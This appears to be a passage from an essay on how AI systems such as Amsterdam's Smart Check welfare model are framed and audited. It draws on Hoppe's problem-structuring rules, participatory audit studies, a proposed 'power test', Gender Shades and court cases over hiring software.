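Joint fact-finding depends on the parties being able to name the questions, which may be impossible when they disagree about what the problem is. Hoppe (2018), in *Rules-of-thumb for problem-structuring policy design*, gives officials rules for such problems, which he calls unstructured. He advises them to treat every problem as unstructured at first and narrow it down by asking four questions in order. The right-hand column applies these questions to welfare applications in a city like Amsterdam.

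| Stage | Hoppe's question | What a city might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing the problem | Why is this situation a mess? | Some payments are wrong, investigations leave people short of money, and claimants distrust officials |
| Exploring it | What separates it from a better situation? | Most investigations find no wrongdoing, and some people who qualify never apply |
| Breaking it up | Which of these gaps could anyone close? | Clearer forms could prevent errors, and staff could contact people who miss out, but the city can't set national benefit rates |
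| Choosing | Where is there a real chance of improvement? | The city council decides what to pay for first |

A risk model might still come out of this process, but it would have to compete with a better form.

Hoppe tells designers to spend a third to half of their time finding the right problem, and to prefer a rough solution to the right problem over a polished solution to the wrong one. For Smart Check, a third of the time between the first designs and the live pilot would have been well over a year.

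Hoppe's other rules are about how designers should spend the time. They should set official statistics beside the stories of people affected, particularly when government caused the problem, because the problem is then least likely to show up in its figures. They should also learn the frames missing from mainstream debate and try out several before choosing one, which he calls a frame experiment.

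Designers should then work backwards through a plan, starting from the viewpoint of the staff who must carry it out and the citizens who must respond to it. Dutch policymakers who brought market incentives into health insurance vastly overestimated how willing and able people were to shop around for a cheaper policy. For a police face search, working backwards would mean asking early on whether a tired operator with a long list of faces will check each one.

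Hoppe is more realistic than Schön and Rein about how such a process ends. Analysis can inform the choice of a problem, but the choice is always political, and at some point politicians end the discussion and take responsibility. In Amsterdam, Elisabeth IJmker complained that the city council never got to make that choice.

Hoppe's standard for a good choice is that most stakeholders see it as an improvement or, when improvement is out of reach, that risks and sacrifices are spread fairly. Relying on a majority is a serious weakness because the people who bear an AI system's errors are often a small minority. If a hiring tool saved time for every employer and most applicants but wrongly rejected one applicant in 50, a majority might well call it an improvement. Hoppe bases his rules on research into how officials work, but that doesn't show that officials who follow them make better decisions.

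### Who chooses what an AI audit tests?

The closest equivalent to frame reflection in AI is an audit in which affected people help decide what to look for. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), which surveyed 152 people involved in or close to AI auditing, recommended directly involving those most likely to be harmed. Several later projects and proposals have aimed to do this. They differ mainly in how much say affected people have over what the audit examines and in whether anyone has to respond to the findings.

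For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators at two public elementary schools in Hawai'i, where schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. The researchers chose the topic, which was tools for auditing generative AI, but asked participants open questions about what worried them. One teacher had caught ChatGPT confusing two traditional stories about Maui, a figure in Hawaiian legend.

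The educators wanted a different kind of check from the one an engineer might have built. A citation would not satisfy them, because a proverb or story can have several legitimate interpretations. One group wanted to see who had taught the author, because its members used that to decide whether to trust an interpretation. A standard accuracy test would not have captured this, because it requires a right answer to compare with.

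The workshop participants also disagreed with one another. Those in one workshop wanted state education officials to oversee the tool, those in another wanted no government involvement, and those in a third preferred to leave it to each school. Most participants found a maths puzzle about picking pineapples offensive because of the fruit's part in Hawai'i's colonisation, but some saw no bias in the puzzle.

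The workshops led the researchers to drop one plan, a general-purpose tool for the islands' educators, because it might flatten knowledge that belongs to particular places and families. They could make this change because the project was theirs. No AI company had to respond, and the researchers designed a tool but did not build a working one. Zhao and colleagues accept that a community may reasonably decide not to use AI at all, although the educators most opposed to it may not have volunteered for an after-school workshop.

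WeAudit, a system for auditing image generators, connects users more directly with the people who build AI. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 45 students at an American university use it to test the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers chose the generator and asked the students to find harmful pictures, but the students decided what to ask for and what counted as harmful. One student from Pakistan thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" looked fine until they compared them with the pictures of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. The students wrote 164 reports, and ten industry practitioners who looked at them found them useful and could imagine using the system in their own work. None of the practitioners' companies had to act on a report, and the study records no change to a product.

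To check the reports, Deng and colleagues asked 84 online workers whether they could understand why each reporter saw a harm, and on average about 80% could. But in a few cases every member of the research team understood a report and most of the workers did not. The researchers suspect that these reporters belonged to groups with few members among the workers. A company that acted only on complaints most checkers understood would discard some of the knowledge it had asked users to provide.

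A follow-up paper, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), gives AI agents a part in each step. The agents suggest what to test, point out possible failures, draft the report and combine the findings. Practitioners then decide which findings deserve attention. This could save volunteers a lot of work, but the suggestions may also steer them towards harms that developers already know how to describe.

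The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain data from the largest online platforms, but the AI Act, as it stood in 2024, gave researchers and civil society groups no similar right. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) proposed giving both a legal right to access data and models, at least for high-risk systems. A welfare rights group could then choose its own question and test a model without relying on the developer's goodwill. The company would have to hand over the data, but access alone would not oblige it to change anything. Because this is a proposal for new law, it has not led to any decisions about particular systems.

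### The power test

In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (August 2026) go further and propose requiring auditors to ask who chose the question. They start with an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost as a substitute for how ill the patient was. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the proportion of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

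The power test would cover who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors and who can contest a decision. On the first question, an organisation would have to say which alternatives it had considered and what would happen without automation. Affected communities would also have standing to influence a system's aims before anyone used it. Regulators could add these requirements to existing impact assessments and purchasing rules, so the deployer would have to answer the questions. Nobody seems to have applied the test to a real system yet.

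The health example gives the proposal only limited support, because doctors, patients and hospital managers could all accept that sicker people should get extra care. A badly chosen measure had hidden a problem they shared, and researchers found the fault through a fairly ordinary comparison of data. The test would matter more for a system like Smart Check, where people disagreed about the aim. It would have required Amsterdam to explain in writing why it wanted a model instead of, for example, more staff to help people fill in the form, but a city could write a good explanation without changing its plans.

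Ragnedda and Ruiu anticipate the objection that auditors should not decide public policy. They reply that a system's aim is already a policy choice, and that auditors would only make it visible. This reply is convincing but incomplete, because someone else with the power to reject that choice has to read the audit's findings.

### Audits that settle nothing

An audit that leads to no decision may still be useful. Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Making Algorithms Public* that an audit can deepen a community's understanding of a system even if it gives no definite answer. Borrowing an example from statistics teaching, they explain that an auditor can test whether a coin is fair, and a broader audit can test whether the person tossing it cheats. Neither can establish whether a coin toss is a fair way to make the decision, but either may prompt people to ask.

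The best case for frame reflection is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit of three commercial systems that labelled faces as male or female. The systems were least accurate for women with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM accepted the results and promised improvements, and two years later a second audit found no significant differences by gender or skin colour in the systems from the first audit. Opponents of police surveillance cited the same results as a reason to end police use of face analysis, and worried that more accurate software would strengthen surveillance. The audit identified a fault the companies could repair and made their critics' argument better informed, but the two groups never agreed on what the problem was.

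As a general defence of audits, this is too generous, because an audit can hardly fail if both settling a question and provoking a wider argument count as success. A stricter test, as with settlements, is whether people gained any power to act. *Gender Shades* passes, because Geiger and colleagues report that it strengthened later calls for government agencies to stop using such technology. Their case of ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunshots by sound, is less encouraging. The company resisted a full audit, and outsiders could not safely run their own, presumably because that would mean firing guns in a city. Public concern about the system grew, but residents could not find out how often it mistook other noises for gunfire.

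### When people need a ruling

Courts have to decide even when the experts disagree. In Folkes v. Chadd, an English case from the 1780s, prominent engineers testified on both sides about whether an embankment had caused a harbour to deteriorate, and the parties still needed a verdict. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are in a similar position in their suit against Eightfold. They want to know whether they have a legal right to see and correct their reports. A sympathetic conversation with the company could not give them that right, but a judge could, even if neither side changed its view of hiring software.

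People may also have good reason to distrust an invitation to talk. Shmueli and colleagues observe that people who think dialogue will reinforce an unfair balance of power tend to turn to courts or protest. Alton Park residents once caught rats in public housing and released them at hearings in city hall. The long dialogue with the chemical company came after decades of litigation, and such pressure may give a stronger party a reason to listen.

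Courts answer only the questions that the law recognises, and they can be slow. Derek Mobley's suit against Workday has gone on for about three years without a ruling on whether the software discriminates. A legislature can settle a question of values for everyone at once, but a rule may achieve little if the agency in charge rarely checks compliance, as with New York's hiring law. Prohibition is the clearest remedy where no version of a system would be acceptable, or where its mistakes can't be undone. But it also removes any benefits and, as in Amsterdam, can leave older biases in place.

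Deliberation also takes time and effort, often from people who can least spare them. Ten years of dialogue was a long time for residents beside a chemical plant, and it would be useless to a defendant who is in jail today because of a risk score. The WeAudit researchers began with students partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities, which was considerate but left out many of the people whose experience they most needed.

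Much depends on whether the system keeps running during the talks. If police may go on using face searches during a consultation, only the critics have a reason to hurry. If the searches must stop until it ends, police forces have a reason too, though some of the burden then falls on victims of crime. The choice is easier for a system that nobody relies on yet, such as Smart Check before its pilot. A law could require the city to leave the model off until it had answered the claimants' objections in writing and elected councillors had voted on it. The city could still go ahead, but the delay would be harder on the people who wanted the model than on the people it would score.
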